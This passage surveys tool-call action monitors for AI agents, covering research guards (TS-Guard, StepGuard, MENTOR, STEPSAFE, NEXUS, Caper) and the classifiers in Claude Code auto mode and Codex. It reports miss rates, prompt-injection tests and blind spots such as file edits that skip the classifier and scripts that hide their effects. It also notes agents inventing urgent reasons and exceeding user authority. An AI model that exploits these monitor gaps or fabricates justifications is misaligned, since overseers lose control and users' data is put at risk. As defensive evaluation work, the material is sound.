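An action monitor is a set of rules or a model that allows or blocks each proposed tool call. It can stop an action that every earlier safeguard missed. Unlike the streaming classifiers above, many action monitors also read earlier tool results, such as the contents of the password file in the repository run.

### Judging an action before its result exists

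In *ToolSafe*, Mou and colleagues define the monitor's task as a function of four inputs:

yₜ = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T)

Here aₜ is the proposed action, including any reasoning the agent wrote before the call, and Hₜ is the history of earlier actions and results. The user's request is u, and T holds the tool descriptions, if the monitor has them. The output yₜ rates the action as safe, controversial or unsafe.

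The monitor's inputs do not include oₜ, the result of the proposed action, because the action has not run yet. A judge that grades a finished trajectory has this result and everything that followed, so it can detect that a payment went through or that data reached a stranger, but too late to prevent either.

A guard model that judges whole trajectories well can still judge single steps poorly. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentDoG, a guard model that diagnoses agent trajectories, with the general-purpose model it was built on. AgentDoG classified more finished trajectories correctly (74.1% against 70.5%) but far fewer single steps (52.5% against 79.3%). Over-flagging may explain its poor result on steps, since in a further breakdown it caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but correctly passed only 26.5% of safe ones.

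Mou and colleagues built a test set for single steps, TS-Bench, from the logs of three agent safety benchmarks. An unsafe step in it can stem from a harmful user request or from a prompt injection. The agent may be calling a tool that is harmful in itself, or an ordinary tool with risky arguments. The published scores of their own guard model, TS-Guard, imply these error rates when controversial steps count as unsafe:

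| Source of the steps | Number of steps | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 1,220 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| ASB (mainly prompt injection) | 5,237 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 731 | 3.0% | 46.1% |

The low rates on ASB are partly due to training on other subject areas of the same benchmark. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard flagged nearly half of the safe steps, perhaps because a suspicious request makes even its harmless steps look bad. The 7.4% false alarm rate quoted earlier therefore depends heavily on the kind of work the agent does.

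### Rules written in advance

The simplest action monitor compares each call with a list of written rules. It always gives the same verdict on the same call, and an operator can trace that verdict to a specific rule. But a rule about single calls cannot express an order of events, such as "get approval before you pay".

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates a procedural manual into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen before, after or at some point during a process. It then works out which tool calls those statements permit at each step. In the paper's running example, a company's travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat available.

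For a trip from x to y, the first requirement becomes

¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W checked(x, y)

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and W means "until, if that ever happens". The agent may book neither a train nor a flight until it has checked the distance. The second requirement is

G (short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y))

G means "at every point from now on". Once a check returns less than 500 km, the agent may never book a flight on that route. An agent that did nothing would satisfy both formulas, so a third requires a successful booking before the task ends:

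F (train_ok(x, y) ∨ flight_ok(x, y))

F means "at some point". The variables x and y distinguish the routes, so a short distance on one route does not ban flights on other routes.

Software then turns the formulas into a graph of possible runs. Each point in the graph records which requirements remain, and the agent's possible calls and their results lead to other points. The software marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. It marks a call as progressing if it brings the agent closer to completing a duty. At the start of the travel task, it marks any booking as unsafe and the distance check as progressing. It also marks ending the task as unsafe until a booking has succeeded.

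A separate program checks the arguments. Suppose the distance turns out to be 700 km and the agent tries to book a business-class flight. The order of calls is correct, but the user gave no urgent reason, so MENTOR blocks the call and suggests economy class. When the operator can access the model's token probabilities, MENTOR can also act earlier by setting to zero the probability of any token that could only lead to the name of a forbidden tool.

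Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task in line with the manual in all five runs. Across the four subject areas of the MANTRA benchmark, this rate rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and by 3 to 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each area had only 43 to 57 tasks, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. On the banking tasks of another benchmark, AgentOrca, the rate for the small open model Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76%. A stronger open model, Qwen3.6, had less room to improve and went from 82% to 90%.

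The suggestions appear to account for much of this benefit. When guards only blocked calls, agents often kept repeating the blocked call. Even with MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini passed all five runs on only 40% of the retail tasks.

The method also depends on translating the manual into formulas correctly. One language model writes the formulas, a second writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements between them. Agreement suggests that the formulas match the manual but doesn't prove it, and compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation. The experiments measured compliance with manuals rather than resistance to attack, so there are no miss or false alarm rates to compare with those of the trained guards.

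### Guards that learn from matched examples

A trained guard can, in principle, judge tools and situations that the author of a written rule did not foresee. TS-Guard, for example, checks before each call whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to an attack from outside, and whether the action is safe. Its training reward starts at 1 and drops by 1/3 for each of these judgments it gets wrong.

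A monitor's effect also depends on how the software responds to its verdict. Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. Without a monitor, 56.2% of the injected attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 26.9% of the users' tasks. Ending the run at each detection cut attack success to 1.0% but also lowered task completion to 20.8%. When the software instead sent the guard's analysis back to the agent and let it try something else, attack success was 1.2% and task completion rose to 42.8%. Completion can rise above the unmonitored level because an agent that ignores an injection can return to the user's task.

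With a smaller agent on ASB, giving the agent the full analysis instead of only the safety rating reduced the attack success rate from 26.0% to 7.0%.

A trained guard can also learn shortcuts, such as treating every payment tool as dangerous. Zheng and colleagues designed StepGuard's training data to prevent this. A language model writes a run in which the agent makes an unsafe call at one planned point. The software keeps everything before that point and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent declines the risky action, and in the other it notices the risk and takes a safer route. The data also includes a separate harmless run that uses the same tools.

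A set like this built from the repository run would share steps 1 to 4. At step 5, the agent would upload the settings file in one version, refuse to in another, and share only the error message in the third. The history is the same in all three, so the guard can't predict the label from it and has to use the action. Adding the harmless runs raised StepGuard's F1 score on the AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2 without increasing the number of training examples.

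After a first stage of training on 3,000 examples, StepGuard was too cautious. Zheng and colleagues followed this with reinforcement learning on another 4,000. The guard writes several verdicts for each example, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct verdict earns 0.5, and naming the right kind of risk as well earns another 0.5. The researchers then weight each update by the guard's current errors:

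weight of a safe example = 1 + λ × max(−Δ, 0)

weight of an unsafe example = 1 + λ × max(Δ, 0)

Δ is the guard's accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, adjusted for a target gap, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the target gap is zero and the guard gets 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe ones right, Δ is −0.2. With λ at 2, safe examples get a weight of 1.4 and unsafe ones a weight of 1. Another factor corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in a batch.

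| Training | Safe cases flagged | Unsafe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 30.7% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Fixed extra weight on safe cases | 14.6% | 22.5% |
| Weights that follow the guard's errors | 21.6% | 13.6% |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the changing weights cut false alarms by about three percentage points but raised misses by about two, so they mainly replaced one kind of error with the other. The change was still worthwhile in live use, where the agent completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks instead of 85.3% and attack success rose by only 0.3 points.

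Zheng and colleagues also ran several guards with the same agent, built on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AgentDyn is a prompt injection benchmark whose environments are more changeable than AgentDojo's. The AgentHarm harm score measures how far the agent carries out harmful requests. ShieldAgent is an earlier guard model.

| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed |
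|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| ShieldAgent | 18.1% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 1.3 | 18.7% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 3.4 | 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped nearly all attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. It did worse on AgentDyn, where almost one in ten attacks still succeeded, and on AgentHarm, where the agent failed about a quarter of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed.

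Accuracy alone hides some of these differences. Both teams measured TS-Guard's accuracy on the AgentDojo steps as 91.7%. But the F1 score in Zheng and colleagues' test implies that TS-Guard missed about 27% of the unsafe steps, far more than in the original test, and flagged almost none of the safe ones. The teams may have treated its middle rating, "controversial", differently. StepGuard's scores on the same steps imply that it missed under 3% of the unsafe steps and flagged 5% to 6% of the safe ones.

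StepGuard's training data is synthetic, so its results on other material matter. A version trained on only two kinds of risk correctly classified 74.9% of cases across six other kinds, close to the 76.8% of a version trained on all eight. On 100 complete agent runs that people had checked, half of them unsafe, the finished guard flagged 88% of the unsafe runs but also 24% of the safe ones. Many of the safe runs contained an attack that the agent had resisted.

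### Learning when to step in

A label of "unsafe" on one step tells a guard nothing about the steps before it, where a question to the user might have been enough. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, trained a guard that can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the action. For each unsafe run, a language model marked three points in the training data: the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. The reward for each decision depends on where the step falls:

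| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk visible yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, policy not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Policy-breaking step, harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After that step, harm still preventable later | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the repository run, the upload at step 5 breaks the policy, and that step is also the last chance to prevent the leak, so only stopping earns a positive reward there. If the annotation placed the first visible risk at step 4, when the agent opens the password file, asking would earn the guard the highest reward at that step.

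Training compares several responses to the same step, so a mistake later in the run can't count against an earlier correct decision. It also gives half of the total weight to steps that need an intervention, because routine steps would otherwise outweigh them.

The data also didn't explain why a safe step that looked risky was acceptable. Gu and colleagues therefore collected the guard's repeated false alarms and had the guard write rules about when such actions are harmless. They kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar known violations. In a test on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe runs of the same task, this feedback raised the share of pairs in which the guard judged both runs correctly from 68.2% to 75.5%.

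The main test used 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. A miss means the guard didn't intervene in time to prevent the harm, and a false alarm means it intervened at any point in a safe run.

| Guard | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 24.2% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
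| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted as a monitor | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted as a monitor | 18.0% | 17.5% |

The smaller StepSafe missed fewer unsafe runs and interrupted fewer safe ones than either StepGuard or TS-Guard. The larger version missed fewer unsafe runs but interrupted more safe ones. Two large general-purpose models did better overall without special training, so the main reason to use small trained guards is probably that they cost less to run.

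The smaller StepSafe's timing was still imperfect. It intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one action before that in 29.4%, and earlier still in 19.5%. Some of these earliest interventions may have been false alarms that happened to fall in an unsafe run. The recorded agents also couldn't respond to a question or choose another action, so the test doesn't show how StepSafe would affect task completion.

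### Allow, block, confirm or revise

Some calls are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. A call that deletes a folder may be what the user wants, and a command that affects too many files may only need a narrower file pattern. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with a small learned model to choose among four responses.

NEXUS checks a whole plan, meaning an ordered list of tool calls, before any of them runs. Each entry includes the tool's arguments, the permissions it needs and whether its effects are reversible. Nine rules look for problems such as missing permissions, access to sensitive data or an exceeded budget. An inspector searches the arguments for credentials, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses. A statistical model then uses nine features of the plan, such as its length and number of deletions, to compute a risk score between 0 and 1.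 NEXUS applies the first row that fits:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation, risk score at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical violation, lower risk score | Ask the user to confirm |
| A high-severity violation | Ask the user to confirm |
| A medium-severity violation | Return the plan for revision |
| None of these, risk score at least 0.70 | Ask the user to confirm |
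| Anything else | Allow |

On 128 synthetic plans, the risk score raised the share of correct responses from 36.7% with rules alone to 64.1%. It did so by blocking plans that the rules alone would have sent to the user. It did not improve the basic distinction between safe and unsafe plans.

Hossain and colleagues then wrote 200 harder plans that avoided the vocabulary of their rules. Of the 35 plans that should have run, NEXUS stopped 16, mostly to ask for confirmation. Of the 71 it should have blocked, it blocked 30, asked the user to confirm 35 and allowed 6. It never asked for a revision, although 40 plans needed one, and it let 15 of those run unchanged. These counts add up to 97 correct responses, or 48.5%, but the summary results give 43.5%. GPT-4o scored 55.5%, so choosing among the four responses is difficult for a large model too.

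NEXUS can be roughly compared with the trained guards on the R-Judge benchmark. It had an F1 score of 86.1 on 564 agent records, while in Zheng and colleagues' tests TS-Guard scored 76.5 and StepGuard 89.6. A good set of rules can therefore compete with a trained guard when the danger is visible in the calls, though 1.3 points of NEXUS's score come from an added rule for smart-home devices. Hossain and colleagues did not connect NEXUS to a live agent, so its effect on completed tasks is unknown.

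*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges rules and a model differently. A trigger lets each action through, blocks it or sends it to a language model for inspection. A third component turns the model's findings into guidance for the agent or removes risky content from what the agent reads. Another language model improves the three components one at a time, using test runs scored by "safe success", the share of runs in which the attack fails and the agent completes its task. A monitor that blocks everything therefore scores zero. A design guide for one monitor model worked less well with another, so an operator who changes the model may have to repeat the tuning.

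### What the monitor may read

A monitor needs tool results as context, but those results can contain a prompt injection. A monitor built on a language model reads the same injected text as the agent, so the text could mislead both.

The clearest measured effect is a rise in false alarms. On the AgentDojo steps, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, flagged about 78% of the safe steps, and ShieldAgent flagged about 54%. Mou and colleagues explain that an injection anywhere in the history often led these models to label a harmless action unsafe. TS-Guard is meant to prevent this by separately checking whether the proposed action is linked to the attack. StepGuard's training serves a similar purpose because it includes runs in which the agent encounters an injection and handles it correctly.

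NEXUS avoids the problem by not reading free text. In a test with 100 attacked plans and 100 harmless counterparts, it stopped every attacked plan and allowed 99 of the harmless ones. But it also doesn't read the user's request, so it did poorly on AgentHarm, where harmful and harmless requests often call for the same tools. Its published scores there imply that it flagged about 70% of the harmful cases and 68% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

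In MENTOR, a language model reads each free-text result and reduces it to one label from a short list, such as "500 km or more". The rule checker receives only the label, so instructions injected into the text can't reach it directly. They could still cause the model to choose the wrong label, and the checker would then apply its rules to a false fact.

Another option is to record where information came from. Zheng and colleagues tagged each argument in their generated training runs as coming from the user, a tool result or the system. In the repository run, an upload address from the user would be much less suspicious than one from a file. Liu and colleagues found that tracing the source of an instruction was especially useful against malicious tool results.

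The agent's own explanation raises a similar difficulty. It may give a good reason for opening a sensitive file, such as a failing test that mentions the file. But Anand and colleagues saw agents invent an urgent reason to book business class. A monitor that accepted this explanation would have approved the booking. MENTOR takes the urgency of a trip from the user's request, so the invented reason has no effect. A monitor that does read the agent's reasoning could likewise accept a claim only if the request or a tool result supports it.

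### Rules and a trained guard on the repository run

In the five-step repository example, both designs should let the agent read the files, edit them and run the tests. They would probably disagree at step 4, when the agent tries to open the settings file. A rule that protects all password files would block the call or require the user's approval. A trained guard that had read the error message would probably allow it, because the failing test gives the agent a reason to look in the file.

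For step 5, suppose the operator has written a narrow rule that no password file may leave the machine. A broader rule in MENTOR's notation would be

G (opened_passwords → G ¬public_upload)

Once an agent has opened a password file, this rule blocks it from uploading anything to a public site for the rest of the run. The table compares both rules with a trained guard that reads the request and history, on the original upload and three variations of it.

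| Proposed call | Narrow rule | Broader rule | Trained guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the settings file to a public site | Blocks | Blocks | Probably blocks, if it connects the file with the passwords in step 4's result |
| Post the test's output, which happens to include a password, in a public bug report | Allows, because the call names no password file | Blocks, if the rule covers bug reports | May block, if it notices the password |
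| Publish the tidied documentation | Allows | Blocks | Probably allows |
| Copy the settings file to the company's password store, as the user asked | Blocks | Allows, because the store is not public | Probably allows |

The rules are deterministic, so the narrow rule will always get two of the four calls wrong and the broader rule will always get one wrong. The trained guard could get all four right, but this isn't guaranteed, and an injection in one of the files from step 1 could change its answers. An operator could use the narrow rule to block the first call and leave the second and third to the guard. The fourth call would need an exception to the rule, because a guard that runs after the rule can't approve a call the rule has blocked.

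## Tool-call monitors in daily use at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now run action monitors on their customers' everyday work. The monitors decide whether to allow risky commands, which users previously had to approve one by one. Few users gave these approval requests much thought. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of them, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval.

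### How auto mode handles a tool call

Anthropic's monitor, auto mode, combines fixed rules with a language model called the transcript classifier, which judges only the calls that the rules leave open. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, gives the order of the checks:

1. The software compares the call with the user's permission rules. A matching rule can allow the call, block it or require the user's approval.
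2. If no rule applies, the software allows actions that only read, along with edits to files in the working directory. A few protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration, are exempt from this automatic approval.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage answers with a single token, yes or no, and its instructions favour blocking.
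4. If the first stage flags the call, the same model reads the same text again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If the second stage confirms the flag, the call does not run. The agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand.
6. When a call does run, a separate probe scans the result for prompt injections before the agent reads it. If the text looks suspicious, the software adds a warning.

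Steps 3 and 4 form a cascade like the ones described for streaming classifiers. The probe in step 6 only warns the agent, so it cannot stop an action by itself. Anthropic does not say whether the probe reads activations, as the probes described earlier do, or only text.

When auto mode starts, the software suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous calls would never reach the classifier. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also explains that edits inside the project skip the classifier because they make up most routine coding and a user can review them later through version control.

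In March, if no user was present, Claude Code ended the run once the agent reached the limit on repeated blocks. According to the later documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, so an unattended agent can keep trying after its twentieth block.

When an agent delegates part of its task to another agent, the classifier checks the instructions before the second agent starts. Without this check, every delegated task would look to the second agent's classifier as if the user had authorised it, because the instructions appear where the user's message normally would. The classifier reviews the second agent's actions as they happen and again at the end, in case an injection has redirected the agent. A flag from the final review adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

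Applied to the repository run, the checks would probably work as follows:

| Step | Treatment in auto mode |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the files | Runs without the classifier; the probe scans the contents |
| 2. Edit several files | Runs without the classifier |
| 3. Run the tests | Goes to the classifier, unless the user has a narrow rule that allows the test command |
| 4. Open the settings file | Runs without the classifier, because it only reads |
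| 5. Upload the file to a public site | Goes to the classifier, which should block it because the user never asked to share the file |

### What the classifier reads

Most monitors in the previous section read the agent's whole history, but auto mode withholds much of it from its classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple file reads and searches. It doesn't receive the agent's own prose or the results of its calls.

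Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier never reads the file, but it can still recognize the action as unauthorized because the user did not ask for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

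The classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when the developers added the agent's messages and the tool results to its input. When they gave it only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The main drawback is that the classifier cannot check where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. Later versions fill some of these gaps with facts that the software collects itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks for such changes and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload is going to a public or private code repository. Where no such check is possible, the classifier may have to block the action. One default rule stops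 the agent from deleting a folder whose name appears only in an earlier tool result, until the agent writes out the exact path.

The classifier also decides how far the user's permission extends. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not cover deleting a whole batch of them. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block every push until the user withdraws the restriction. The classifier finds this restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision, because Claude Code does not store it as a rule. In a long session, the software may condense the conversation and lose the message, so a user who needs a guarantee has to write a permission rule.

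### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic published the first error rates with the engineering account. It measured them on three sets of tool calls: 10,000 from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary calls | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
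|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear a call that the first stage flagged, but it never reviews a call that the first stage let through. It can therefore only reduce the number of blocks. Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage flags about 850, and the second clears all but 40. It also clears some dangerous calls. If m₁ is the share of dangerous calls that the first stage misses, and m₂ the share of the remaining ones that the second stage wrongly clears, then

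total miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Since m₁ is 6.6% and the total is 17%, m₂ is about 11%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the repository's history. The developers tried to correct this with different instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix they found outweighed its benefits.

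The 17% figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only about nine of the 52 actions, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the set omits any overreach that nobody noticed. The company described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

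### People and auto mode on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison with human reviewers. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with Claude Code. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. No dangerous command ever ran. Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

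| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human reviewers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which is an advantage in long agent runs, where a person would have to keep reading carefully for hours.

The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test cases that depend on what the user meant, which had caused most of the misses in March. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode. The results are good evidence that auto mode does better than people who approve commands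 out of habit, but they provide little evidence about how it compares with a reviewer who reads each command.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes work by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier tasks.

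Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier for weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These rates cover both attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had withheld. The improvement carried over to the withheld attacks, where the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

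Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections against Claude Code version 2.1.205 at Anthropic's request. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the auto mode result mainly reflects the models' own resistance, which left auto mode almost no attacks to block.

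Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans that August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward. In October, Anthropic announced that it was extending the mode to most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic staff told the software developer and blogger Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it.

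Some customers still limit when they use auto mode or what it can approve. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of case studies for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every call himself when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which the company takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, about 10% of harmless sessions with 26 checked calls would also contain a block, so that share alone isn't enough evidence.

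### Ambiguous tasks and unchecked file edits

The least favourable result comes from an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode within weeks of its launch. In the test tasks, the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. For example, an agent might have to clean up branches, cancel a job, restart a service or delete old build files without knowing exactly which ones the user meant. The 128 prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects the action could affect and how much damage a mistake would do.

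The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises the study, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a Claude Opus model judged which actions exceeded the user's authority, with people checking its labels. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. The published rates and totals imply the following counts:

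| Actions | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

File edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Relying on the user to review these edits later assumes that the edits affect only the project's code. The miss rate was 92.9% in the tasks about deleting build files, where agents often edited such files instead.

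The classifier itself caused the other 64 misses, so checking every file edit would not have solved the problem. Its decisions seem to have depended more on how dangerous an action looked than on whether the user had allowed it. The miss rate was 94.4% for actions that could affect the fewest objects and 77.6% for those that could affect the most, so a deletion of one wrong object was especially likely to get through. The false alarm rate rose from 9.2% for tasks in low-risk environments to 34.8% for tasks in high-risk ones.

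### How a miss rate can be 17% in one test and 81% in another

A miss rate describes a monitor on a particular set of dangerous actions, and the five sets here differ greatly.

| Dangerous actions | Who produced the result | What was tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 overreaching actions from real work | Anthropic | Launch version, with Sonnet 4.6 as classifier | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | Launch version, with Sonnet 4.6 as classifier | 5.7% |
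| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, with paid testers from a vendor | Version not stated; published August 2026 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks in real coding runs | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Improved classifier; published August 2026 | 7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues, independently | Early version, with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent | 81.0% |

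Chance cannot explain the gap between 17% and 81%, because Ji and colleagues' 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% is far above the range for Anthropic's 52 actions. They attribute the gap to the different workload and do not regard the two figures as contradictory. Their prompts placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, where the classifier has trouble. Most calls in ordinary work are far from any such boundary. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

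False-alarm rates of 0.4% on employees' calls and 19.8% on ambiguous calls can both be correct if few everyday calls are ambiguous. An operator cannot assume that either rate will hold in a new setting. The 0.4% rate is the better guide to how often false alarms will interrupt routine coding. The results of Ji and colleagues are more relevant to an agent that manages shared servers on brief instructions.

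Since that study, Anthropic has released versions that block many more kinds of action by default, including deleting long-lived resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name. The classifier model is now normally Claude Sonnet 5. These changes may have reduced the misses among calls that the classifier checks. Ordinary edits inside the working directory still skip the classifier, so the other source of misses remains.

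### Commands that hide their effects

A classifier that reads a shell command may not be able to tell what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. A configuration file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command may remove only the build folder in one project but also remove the source code in another.

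Anthropic's instructions partly cover this problem. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can evaluate the script's text from the agent's earlier tool calls. But if the script was already in the repository, its contents appear only in tool results, which the classifier never receives.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% in a simpler agent setup without any approval. On 682 coding tasks from the SABER benchmark, where the harm was often easier to recognise, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. TS-Guard, the trained guard from the previous section, did worse than auto mode on both sets. The researchers used the official Claude Code software but replaced Anthropic's agent model with GLM-5.3-Flash and its classifier model with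 GPT-5.6 Luna, so their results apply more to the design of auto mode than to the product customers use.

The monitor Caper runs each command before deciding whether to keep its changes. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, switches off the network and runs the command while recording what happens. A language model then checks a short report of the changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read. If the model approves, the software keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

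Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same agent and judging model, reduced the rate of harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Each hidden-harm task also had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In a simpler agent setup, Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe ones. When the judging model had to predict a command's effects instead of reading a record of them, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the safe commands.

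It is safe to run a command before judging it only if the software can undo everything the command does. Caper cannot reverse a payment or recall an email, so an operator has to keep such effects inside the isolated workspace until the model has decided. A command can also behave differently on a later run, and neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper. Within these limits, the comparison shows that much of auto mode's weakness in catching hidden harm came from missing information rather than poor judgment.

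### Codex checks requests to leave its sandbox

Codex first limits the agent's access and uses a model only to review requests to go beyond those limits. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without approval, but cannot use the network. It must ask for approval to do anything else. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the Auto-review mode keeps the same limits but has a second agent judge these requests instead of the user.

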